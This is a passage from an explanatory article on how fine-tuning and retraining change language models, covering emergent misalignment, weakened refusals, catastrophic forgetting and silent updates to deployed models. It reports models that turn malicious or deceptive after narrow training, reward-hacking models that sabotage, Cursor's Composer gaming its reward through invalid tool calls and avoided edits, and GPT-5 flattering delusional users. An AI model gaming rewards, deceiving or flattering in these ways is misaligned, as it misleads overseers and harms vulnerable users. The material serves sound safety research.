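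The researchers then examined GPT-4o's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after training on incorrect data and tested each by adding it to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. The feature with the strongest effect is normally active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models improved their behavior. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm.

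This suggests how training on a narrow task could have such broad effects. The model learned from its original training text how villains and sarcastic people talk. Strengthening these features makes bad advice about cars more likely, so it lowers the penalty on every training example. But the features also affect answers about money or politics. They play the same role as the word "invoice" in the spam filter, but nobody can see them in the text. The explanation also fits the control in which users gave a good reason for wanting flawed code, because a helpful assistant would supply it in that case.

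Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

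Other researchers doubt that the models switch to a single evil character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models prompted to act evil behave differently from fine-tuned ones. Wang and colleagues also found that their models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

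### How little retraining reversed the effect

Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. OpenAI reported that 120 examples were enough to reduce the model's rate of misaligned answers to zero. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent after 35 steps of four examples each.

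However, the models did not simply return to their original state. After longer retraining, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The researchers suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the broad effect, while training on the original subject undoes more of what the model learned.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first their results looked even more striking than OpenAI's, because 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model and make it resistant to the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared,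 and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. This does not refute OpenAI's result, which used a different model and data, but anyone who reports a quick recovery should check whether the model has learned to be harmless or only to write in a different style.

### Models that barely changed

Reported rates of emergent misalignment vary widely. Turner and colleagues (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuned models on small sets of harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. A model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent of its answers remained coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights.

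Kaplan describes a study by Dickson (2025), who trained nine openly available models on insecure code. Their misaligned answers remained rare but rose from 0.07 per cent before the training to 0.68 per cent after it. The rate doubled when Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format, which may have made them look more like the code in the training data.

The subject of the training data also matters. Dickson describes the Qwen 2.5 models in the original study as relatively unaffected by insecure code, although one of the two models Giordani singles out is a Qwen 2.5 version for programming. Kaplan reports that Nghiem and colleagues (2026) later found that bad medical advice did make a Qwen 2.5 model misaligned. They ranked training subjects by their effects on six models, and medical and financial advice were among the most harmful. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with mixed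 data, a quarter of the health advice had to be wrong for misalignment to appear, compared with three quarters of the code.

Some of the variation probably comes from the models themselves, because the overlap between two inputs in the formula depends on the weights a model already has. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted this activity in similar ways for the training prompts and the test questions.

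Measurement adds further uncertainty, because another AI model usually judges the answers and the researchers choose the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment rates for identical answers change substantially with the judge or cut-off, and that the usual test doesn't distinguish malice from a general loss of ability. Dickson's 0.68 per cent and Turner's 40 per cent therefore can't show how much more dangerous one dataset is than the other. Comparisons within one study, such as those between correct and incorrect advice, are more reliable.

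It is also unclear how often this would happen in ordinary training, since most of these experiments used deliberately bad data. The cases closest to ordinary training involve models that learn to cheat on programming tasks to get a higher reward. Wang and colleagues found that such a model became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose work Kaplan describes, found misalignment on six evaluations, including sabotage.

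### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even if the training data contain nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2024 by fine-tuning models on widely used collections of ordinary instructions and responses. A company that fine-tunes a model to tutor students in mathematics may therefore unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards.

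Losing refusals is a different problem from emergent misalignment. A model that has lost some of its refusals may help with a crime when asked, but it won't necessarily suggest a bank robbery to someone who needs money. Emergent misalignment can also occur without a clear loss of refusals. When Rao and colleagues tested their misaligned models on a standard set of harmful requests, they found no strong sign of a change.

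Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning on mathematics can affect refusals even if the first training step does not, because that step changes the gradient for later steps, and these can turn towards the directions in weight space that matter for refusals. The gradient formula seems to predict that fine-tuning on mathematics is safe only if one considers just the start of training. Evidence suggests that refusals depend on a small number of directions. If 1,000 of them matter in a model with 8 billion weights, a random change would have only about one eight-millionth of its squared length in those directions.

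An example with two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, shows how fine-tuning on mathematics can damage a model's refusals. The loss on the mathematics training data is −a − γab, where γ measures how strongly the weights interact. Raising a lowers this loss from the start, but raising b lowers it only once a is above 0. Refusals depend only on b, and moving b away from 0 worsens them by ½λb², where λ measures how sensitive they are to b.

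At the start, a small change in b makes no difference to the lessons, so the first step changes only a. But as a grows, raising b helps more. Early in training, a is about t and b is about ½γt² after time t. The damage to refusals is then about λγ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by sixteen. Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast in early training under more general conditions. This could explain why safeguards seem to hold for a while and then fail suddenly. It would also mean that a developer could miss the problem by checking only whether the first updates avoid the sensitive directions.

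They call the damage inevitable, but it is inevitable only if their conditions hold. One condition is that training on the new task interacts with the sensitive directions, and in the example there is no damage if γ is 0. They also assume that the model's safety training is already perfect, although they say that weaker assumptions would be enough. The proof therefore explains how training on mathematics could weaken refusals, but not how often it does.

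Researchers also disagree about whether a few examples cause most of the damage. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by He and colleagues, which traced most of the damage to a small part of the harmless data. But *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports experiments in which subsets chosen at random, or for high or low gradient conflict with safety, all did about the same damage.

Reddy and colleagues offer some evidence that the choice of examples matters. From a dataset of 939,343 training examples, they removed the 20 per cent whose gradients overlapped most with those of unsafe responses. Across three families of models, training on the rest reduced the success rate of an automated attack by up to 22 per cent compared with training on the full dataset, and the models kept most of their abilities. The removed examples included many failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic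 word problems, which few human reviewers would have flagged. These findings can be reconciled if almost any fine-tuning does some damage and certain examples do more. In that case, filtering the data helps, but developers still have to retest refusals after every round of fine-tuning.

### New behaviour or the loss of earlier training

Giordani argues that emergent misalignment is a return to earlier behaviour rather than new behaviour. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, can produce harmful answers because its training text contains so many of them. Later training makes it behave like a helpful assistant. On Giordani's account, fine-tuning on insecure code weakens the effects of that later training. Kaplan adopts the same view.

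Giordani compared three versions of one Qwen model: the base model, the version trained as an assistant, and the assistant after further training on insecure code. The assistant gave a low probability to an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The other two versions gave it higher probabilities that were very similar to each other. When asked to continue "I wish I could", the assistant strongly favoured words such as "help", while the other two spread their probability over more words, including "control" and "erase". This pattern is consistent with the insecure-code training having eroded the assistant training, but the evidence comes from one model family, and two models may give similar probabilities to a text for different reasons.

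The controls show that erosion can't be a general effect of further training, because models trained on secure code or correct advice did not become malicious. Giordani can reply that insecure code, unlike secure code, actively opposes the earlier training. That is reasonable, but it brings the erosion theory closer to its rival, because the model would have to learn something specific from the bad examples.

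Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that erosion of earlier training isn't the only cause of broad misalignment. They repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, mostly in a few narrow areas. After training on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. Loss of safety training can't explain this, because the model had none. But it had learned to be a helpful assistant, and the bad advice may have worn that away.

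OpenAI's later study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, suggests that both things happen. It examined the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Many were related to answering questions and giving sensible advice. Restoring the strongest of these reduced misaligned answers to below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models. Suppressing such features in the original GPT-4o did little to make it malicious, whereas strengthening the toxic persona made it so. Losing the assistant's habits therefore seems to leave a model less protected against becoming malicious, but not to be enough to make it malicious. Vetter and colleagues also found that training strengthened features for deception and weakened those for safety and the assistant's identity.

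None of this requires the model to learn new concepts. Kaplan cites a study by Galichin and colleagues (2026), which found that fine-tuning changes how strongly a model uses its existing features but does not create new ones. Giordani therefore seems right that the malicious behaviour comes from the original training text. However, OpenAI's evidence suggests that training on bad advice makes a model more likely to draw on that text, and doesn't just erode the assistant training that suppressed the behaviour. Training a base model on the same bad advice would be a cleaner test. A base model has no assistant training to lose, so if erosion were the whole explanation, its answers to unrelated questions should not get worse.

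## Continual learning and models that are updated while in use

Training a model on one new task after another can change its other answers at every stage. In a 1989 study, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, such as 1 + 4, and then trained it only on sums that include a 2. The network soon lost its ability to answer the first set. Researchers call this large loss of earlier abilities, caused by training on something new, catastrophic forgetting.

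Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, explain that catastrophic forgetting happens when a network learns tasks in sequence, because training on the second task changes weights that the first depends on. Once the sums with a 1 were no longer in the training data, training no longer penalized mistakes on them.

Continual learning means training a model in successive stages while trying to keep what it learned before. The model has to change enough to learn the new task (plasticity) but not so much that it loses the old ones (stability). A learning rate of zero would give perfect stability, but the model would learn nothing new.

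### How each remedy holds old answers in place

The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay, which keeps old data in the training mix. The training loss becomes L_new + λL_old, where λ sets how much the old data count. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a tiny language model to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them and add modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, learning each new task erased the model's ability to do the earlier ones. In a second run, the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task and used it to generate problems of the earlier kinds. Mixing these into the training data eliminated the forgetting without using any stored examples from earlier tasks.

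Self-generated replay is useful because developers who build on another company's model rarely have its training data. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, it wrote passages that resembled its original training data, including the start of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

Text from earlier training can be used as ordinary training data or to compare the new model with the old one. Suppose the old model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", and the replayed text continues with "all". Ordinary replay pushes that probability up. A KL penalty towards the old model pulls it back towards 0.44, and does the same for the probabilities of the other words. Marek and colleagues compared the two methods while training Llama to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Llama's training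 data is unpublished, so they substituted text from another model's training set. Ordinary replay of this text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the text was also new to Llama. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either the substitute text or Llama's own.

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, needs no old text during the new training. It adds the penalty

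(λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

where θ*_i is the value of weight i after the old task and F_i measures how sensitive the old answers are to that weight. To compute F_i, the developer takes the derivative of the log probability of the model's answers with respect to the weight, squares it and averages over old inputs.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, with F₁ = 10 and F₂ = 0.1, and the new task requires their sum to rise by 1. If the new task's penalty is half the squared shortfall, ordinary gradient descent raises each weight by 0.5. With λ = 1, elastic weight consolidation raises the first weight, to which the old task is more sensitive, by only 0.009 and the second by 0.90. This reduces the estimated damage to the old task, ½ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)², from 1.26 to 0.04, but leaves the sum 0.09 short of its target. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also called *Overcoming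 catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found the same pattern in tests on altered images of handwritten digits, with much less forgetting and slightly poorer learning of new tasks.

For small changes in the weights, ½ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)² approximates the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the old inputs, where θ*_i and θ_i are the old and new values of weight i and F_i is its Fisher information. The approximation treats each weight separately, so it can miss changes in the outputs that come from two weights changing together.

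Developers can also freeze the original weights and train only added ones. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the additions to a large matrix of weights are the product of two thin matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 8 have 65,536 in total. Removing the additions restores the original model exactly, but while they are in place they affect every answer, even though the original weights are frozen. *CLaaS* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues in which LoRA reduced forgetting. But in one of Marek and colleagues' tests, in which a model trained on general web text was then trained on mathematical text, LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning.

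None of these methods can create spare capacity in a network that has none. Marek and colleagues trained small models on English and then on Spanish, with a KL penalty to preserve their English. A model that had been trained on 20 tokens of text per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. One that had been trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. They note that developers train some small, cheap-to-run models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. These may be the hardest to update without making them worse at what they already do.

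### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

The training method also matters. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They used either supervised fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered abilities such as common sense, programming and following instructions.

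Results depend on the training settings, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and retaining old abilities. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed as the model improved at the new task. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp loss on the old benchmarks. The same difference between methods appeared when the researchers trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested it on opening and closing drawers.

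To find out why, they ran a much smaller experiment. They trained a network to recognize pictures of clothes and to answer a picture of a digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. In one supervised version, every even digit was labeled 0 and every odd digit 1. The reinforcement learning version rewarded any answer with the right parity.

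Forgetting followed the same curve for supervised training and reinforcement learning when plotted against KL(old ‖ new), measured on the digits. The curve accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 per cent for the total change in the weights and 58 per cent for that change weighted by sensitivity, as in elastic weight consolidation. In the language models, KL accounted for 71 per cent. The researchers also calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its old answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from staying close to the old model rather than from using rewards.

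Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its earlier behavior because it trains on the model's own answers (on-policy training). Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two different right answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Rewarding correctness moves these probabilities towards 0, 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps the right answers in their old proportions. KL(new ‖ old) is then ln 2.5, or 0.92, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. If supervised examples always contain the rarer right answer, the probabilities move towards 0, 0 and 1, and the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning finds the closest solution, measured by KL(new ‖ old), under conditions that real networks meet only approximately. In the experiment, however, KL(old ‖ new) was the slightly better predictor.

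They acknowledge that they can't explain why a shift on the new task should disrupt unrelated abilities. The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting also doesn't always hold. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that a larger KL divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although each correlation was based on only six models.

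### Self-distillation and the disagreements of 2026

Developers often have example answers but no way to compute a reward. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this situation that uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a question and an example answer, while the student receives only the question and writes a response. Training then moves the student's probability for each token of that response towards the teacher's. The model's weights gradually change so that it can do without the example what it could already do with the example in its context.

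On a tool-use test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 per cent of the problems without examples and all of them with examples in its prompt. The model with examples, which serves as the teacher in self-distillation, still gave answers fairly close to the original model's. Its KL divergence from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning. When one model learned three skills in sequence, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, while supervised fine-tuning lost each skill once training on the next began. Self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning, worked poorly with a 3-billion-parameter model and still caused some forgetting. The trained models also sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text.

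However, the researchers had chosen the settings for each competing method by its score on the new task alone. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) showed that in the tool-use experiment, supervised fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities than with the settings that would be chosen this way, and only 1.03 points lower on the new task. With gentler settings, supervised fine-tuning also learned chemistry and then tool use while keeping earlier abilities about as well as self-distillation did. Self-distillation was less sensitive to its settings, though some of them also made it forget a good deal.

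This contradicts *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), which reported that low learning rates reduce forgetting but fall short on the new task even after longer training. Joshi and colleagues repeated the case in which that study had measured the most forgetting, and found supervised fine-tuning settings that matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. The criticism applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs across many settings, though it may not have tried low enough learning rates for supervised fine-tuning.

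Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of on-policy training by having a small Llama model learn from a larger one. Either the small model (on-policy) or the large one (off-policy) wrote the training text, with everything else the same. At the lower of two learning rates, the small model's average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, five times as large, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Which model wrote the text made little difference to forgetting.

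A lower learning rate probably helps because large steps can overshoot in directions that the new task doesn't need. The gradient formula for small steps leaves out this overshooting, so it predicts that twice as many steps of half the size should have about the same total effect on other answers. Marek and colleagues' results fit the overshooting explanation, since reducing an already low learning rate made training longer but brought little further benefit.

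Developers can also undo part of an update after training. Merging combines the old weights θ and the new weights θ′ as θ + λ(θ′ − θ), so with λ = 0.5 each weight moves half as far. Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) found in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* that merging erased self-distillation's advantage over supervised fine-tuning on hard mathematics problems. They did better still by training an earlier version of the model on the new data and adding the resulting weight changes to the finished model. They argue that a finished model tends to handle new material with the weights its existing skills depend on, so training changes those weights more.

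The new results therefore undermine the claim that on-policy training is necessary, but not the broader idea that a model forgets less if it stays close to its earlier version. A low learning rate and merging are other ways to keep it close. The broader idea also fits a result in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), where supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model, whose own answers were presumably more like the training data.

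Reinforcement learning can also cause severe forgetting over a longer sequence of tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a model on five kinds of image-based problems, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table shows the model's average score on the five tasks, measured immediately after it learned each one and again after it had learned all five.

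| Training method | Just after learning | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7 | 67.3 |

Reinforcement learning lost about half as many points as supervised fine-tuning, a difference in the same direction as *RL's Razor* found. But its 11-point loss was not minimal. Luo and colleagues chose recent tasks that were unfamiliar to the model, and they argue that earlier studies used tasks that were too easy to retain. Their method records which weights changed most during each task and penalizes later changes to them.

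They also dispute where to measure KL. In reinforcement learning, developers usually apply the KL penalty to prompts from the current task, whereas forgetting consists of changed answers to earlier ones. Luo and colleagues prove that the average score on an old task can change by at most

B √(H × KL / 2)

where B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens and KL is the average divergence per token on the old task's inputs. For answers of up to 100 tokens, with scores from 0 to 1, guaranteeing a loss of no more than 10 percentage points requires a divergence of 0.0002 per token. Real losses may be much smaller than this limit. KL on the new task gives no such guarantee, though it may predict forgetting well when the old and new tasks are similar.

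### Products that learn from their users

The programming tool Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests what a programmer might type next. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (September 2025) wrote that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day and that the company was retraining it on which suggestions people accepted. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor was therefore already an exception when Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that today's AI systems "remain static after deployment".

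Jain gives a simplified version of the reward, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If a suggestion has a 40 per cent chance of acceptance, showing it earns 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 on average. At 20 per cent, the average is −0.05, so showing nothing is better. Training on this reward teaches the model to make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance exceeds 25 per cent. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. A programmer with the same code on screen might therefore get a suggestion from one version and none from the next.

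*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, tests the result for major regressions and releases it, as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

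Frequent retraining can also teach a model unwanted behavior. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no negative reward. At another point, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less, and changed the reward.

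These updates change how the model responds to the same inputs for everyone who receives the new version, and the change lasts until later training reverses it. When one programmer rejects suggestions, this can slightly change what another user sees the next day. Jackson and colleagues wrote that they were exploring versions for particular organizations. A provider could go further and store a small set of added weights for each user, which would make lasting changes specific to that user.

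### Weights that change for a single answer

Test-time training updates a model's weights just before it answers. *CLaaS* traces the idea to work by Sun and colleagues in 2020. Their method could rotate a new photograph, briefly train an image classifier to predict the rotation, and then use the updated weights to classify the photograph. This training needs no human label because the correct answer is the rotation the software applied.

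If the system restores its original weights after each answer, it can still be a fixed function of its input. The weights change during the computation, but the same photograph leads to the same update and, apart from random variation, the same answer. If the system keeps the updated weights, its answer also depends on the photographs it processed earlier, so its response to the same photograph can change over time.

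In SEAL, a research system that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues described in 2025, a language model writes its own training material. Given a new passage, it might write out the passage's implications, and the system then fine-tunes the model on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing material that improves its later answers. The updates can persist, but the researchers found that successive updates eroded what the model had learned from earlier ones. *CLaaS* describes research on updating a model from experience it gathers in deployment.

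| | Status | Whose answers change | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Tab and Composer | Product | Everyone who receives the new version | Until later training reverses it |
| Composer for one organization | Under exploration in March 2026 | That organization's users | Until later training reverses it |
| Test-time training that restores the weights | Research | The person asking | One answer or session |
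| Test-time training that keeps the weights | Research | Everyone who shares those weights | Until later training reverses it |
| SEAL | Research | Everyone who shares those weights | Until later training reverses it |

### Which inputs the remedies protect

Replay and KL penalties act directly only on the inputs that developers sample. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes a typical penalty, used while teaching language models a made-up word. At each update, the researchers compared the model with its original version on 100 sentences from a set of 10,000 taken from Wikipedia and books. This should help preserve the models' predictions on ordinary prose. Whether it would also preserve their predictions on computer code depends on how far code and prose rely on the same weights.

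Rare inputs are the least protected. If a kind of request makes up one text in a million, a random sample of 10,000 texts has only a 1 per cent chance of including it. An average can also hide large changes on inputs that are in the sample. A mean KL divergence as small as 0.001 over 10,000 prompts could come from a divergence of 10 on one prompt and zero on the rest.

Elastic weight consolidation has the same limitation, because F_i is calculated from a sample of old inputs. If a weight matters only for inputs outside the sample, its F_i is close to zero and training can change it freely. Luo and colleagues' method, which protects the weights that changed most, also failed to preserve some abilities. After training on the five tasks, their model's average score on 11 other benchmarks rose from 59.5 to 64.3, but its score on RealworldQA, a test of questions about everyday photographs, fell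 from 68.2 to 49.4.

Refusals of dangerous requests are an obvious thing to test after an update. The sample texts that Marek and colleagues quote from Llama resemble web pages and code, not conversations in which a user asks for something harmful, and their measure of forgetting covered only science, common sense and general knowledge. Joshi and colleagues did test refusals and resistance to manipulation, among other abilities. A developer who wants to preserve refusals can add harmful requests to the replay set and penalize changes in the model's responses to them. The set would still contain only a sample of such requests, so the retest after each update should use requests left out of it. On Composer's fastest schedule, the developer would need to retest four or five times a day.

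## Changes in a deployed service whose model name stays the same

Cursor announces that it keeps retraining its models. Customers of many other services see only a name, such as GPT-4 or Claude Sonnet 4, and the company can change the weights, the software or the hidden instructions behind that name without telling them. Outsiders learn about such changes from tests they ran on two dates, automated monitoring, and a few accounts companies published after something went wrong.

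### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered through its API. They asked each version 500 questions, such as whether 17,077 is a prime number, and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, while that of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some enthusiasts took the result as proof of their own impression that GPT-4 had become less useful.

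But all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested both versions on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version could test for primes and that only the model's usual guess had changed.

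Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 randomly chosen composites. They also ran it without the instruction to think step by step, and added a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits leads to 1, as 13 leads to 10 and then to 1. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in the revised paper.

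| | March, no steps requested | March, steps requested | June, no steps requested | June, steps requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 59.6% | 84.0% | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers | 27.0% | 83.6% | 32.0% | 35.2% |

The June version called nearly every number composite, and its 51.1 per cent is about what a program would score by doing so every time. The March version's 84 per cent is harder to explain as guessing. If it still got 97.6 per cent of the primes right, it must have got about 70 per cent of the composites right. The results probably disagree because one set of composites was harder than the other. About 95 per cent of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 have a factor below 30, so a random sample consists mostly of easy cases like 16,450, which the March version rejected because it is even. Narayanan and Kapoor left out the easy cases. For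 19,997, which is prime, the March version's answer listed the possible factors up to 139 and stated that none of them worked, but showed none of the divisions.

The happy-number results are better evidence about what changed. With the instruction to show its steps, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 48 points between the March and June versions, and its average answer shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. The June version had mostly stopped writing out its working when asked to, and the task is hard without working. Without the instruction, the June version did slightly better than the March one, so it had not become worse at answering without written steps.

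Narayanan and Kapoor call this a change in behaviour, as opposed to a loss of capability. A model has a capability if some prompt can bring it out, even if the usual prompt no longer does. They expected GPT-4's capabilities to have survived, because a model acquires them in pretraining, which companies rarely repeat, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows mostly affects which capabilities the model displays. That is a reasonable guess about GPT-4, but further training can also destroy abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. To check whether an ability had survived, a tester would have to try many prompts on the new version. If one restored the old score, the ability would still be there, but if none did, either the ability had gone or the tester had not found the right prompt.

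A change in how a model formats its answers can break software that depends on it, even if the answers are otherwise as good as before. In the first version of Chen and colleagues' study, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as submitted fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June. One reason was that the June version put quotation marks around its code, which stopped an automatic judge from running it. The study did not check separately whether the code inside the marks was as good as before, but a company that fed the output straight into another program would have had a broken product either way. Other changes were probably deliberate. GPT-4 directly answered 21 per cent of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5 per cent in June, and the success rate of a well-known trick for getting round its refusals fell from 78 to 31 per cent.

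*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites the fall from 52 to 10 per cent as drift "without any version change". That is a mistake, because the March and June versions were separate snapshots that customers could choose between. The study that measured the fall shows how much two models sold as GPT-4 can differ, but not that either snapshot changed.

### The same GPT-5 endpoint two months apart

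An endpoint is an address to which software sends requests for a particular model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared results from one endpoint, gpt-5-chat-latest, in mid-August and early October 2025. The August results came from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, and the researchers ran the October tests themselves with 14 of its opening prompts. In one prompt, a user who has slept for two hours believes the lifts in his building are responding to him and asks for a plan to make use of this state.

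Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting and suggestible user for 20 turns. GPT-5 then graded every reply for four kinds of helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help, and four harmful kinds, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. In August, the endpoint's replies contained roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, they contained more helpful behaviour than harmful, by a similar order of magnitude.

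The exact ratios are uncertain because the test used only 14 conversations and a model as the judge. But the researchers also ran the test on GPT-4o's equivalent endpoint, and its results were about the same on both dates. If the simulated user or the grading had changed, GPT-4o's scores should have changed too. The comparison is a rough check, but the best explanation is a real change in what the GPT-5 endpoint served.

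In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI announced that it had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27.3 per cent for the 15 August version to 92.6 per cent for the new one. On a similar set about emotional dependence on ChatGPT, it rose from 50.7 to 97.6 per cent. Some other scores fell slightly, such as accuracy on short factual questions, which went from 46 to 44 per cent.

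This update probably caused the reversal. According to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is currently using, so the update should have reached the endpoint, and it targeted the behaviour that improved. But the link is not established, because Kirgis and colleagues date their tests only to "early October", which could mean before or after the 3rd. Their timeline of ChatGPT's development in 2025 doesn't include the update, and OpenAI doesn't say when the endpoint switched to the new version. An earlier, unannounced change would fit the results equally well. Tests with exact dates before and after 3 October would have come close to settling the question.

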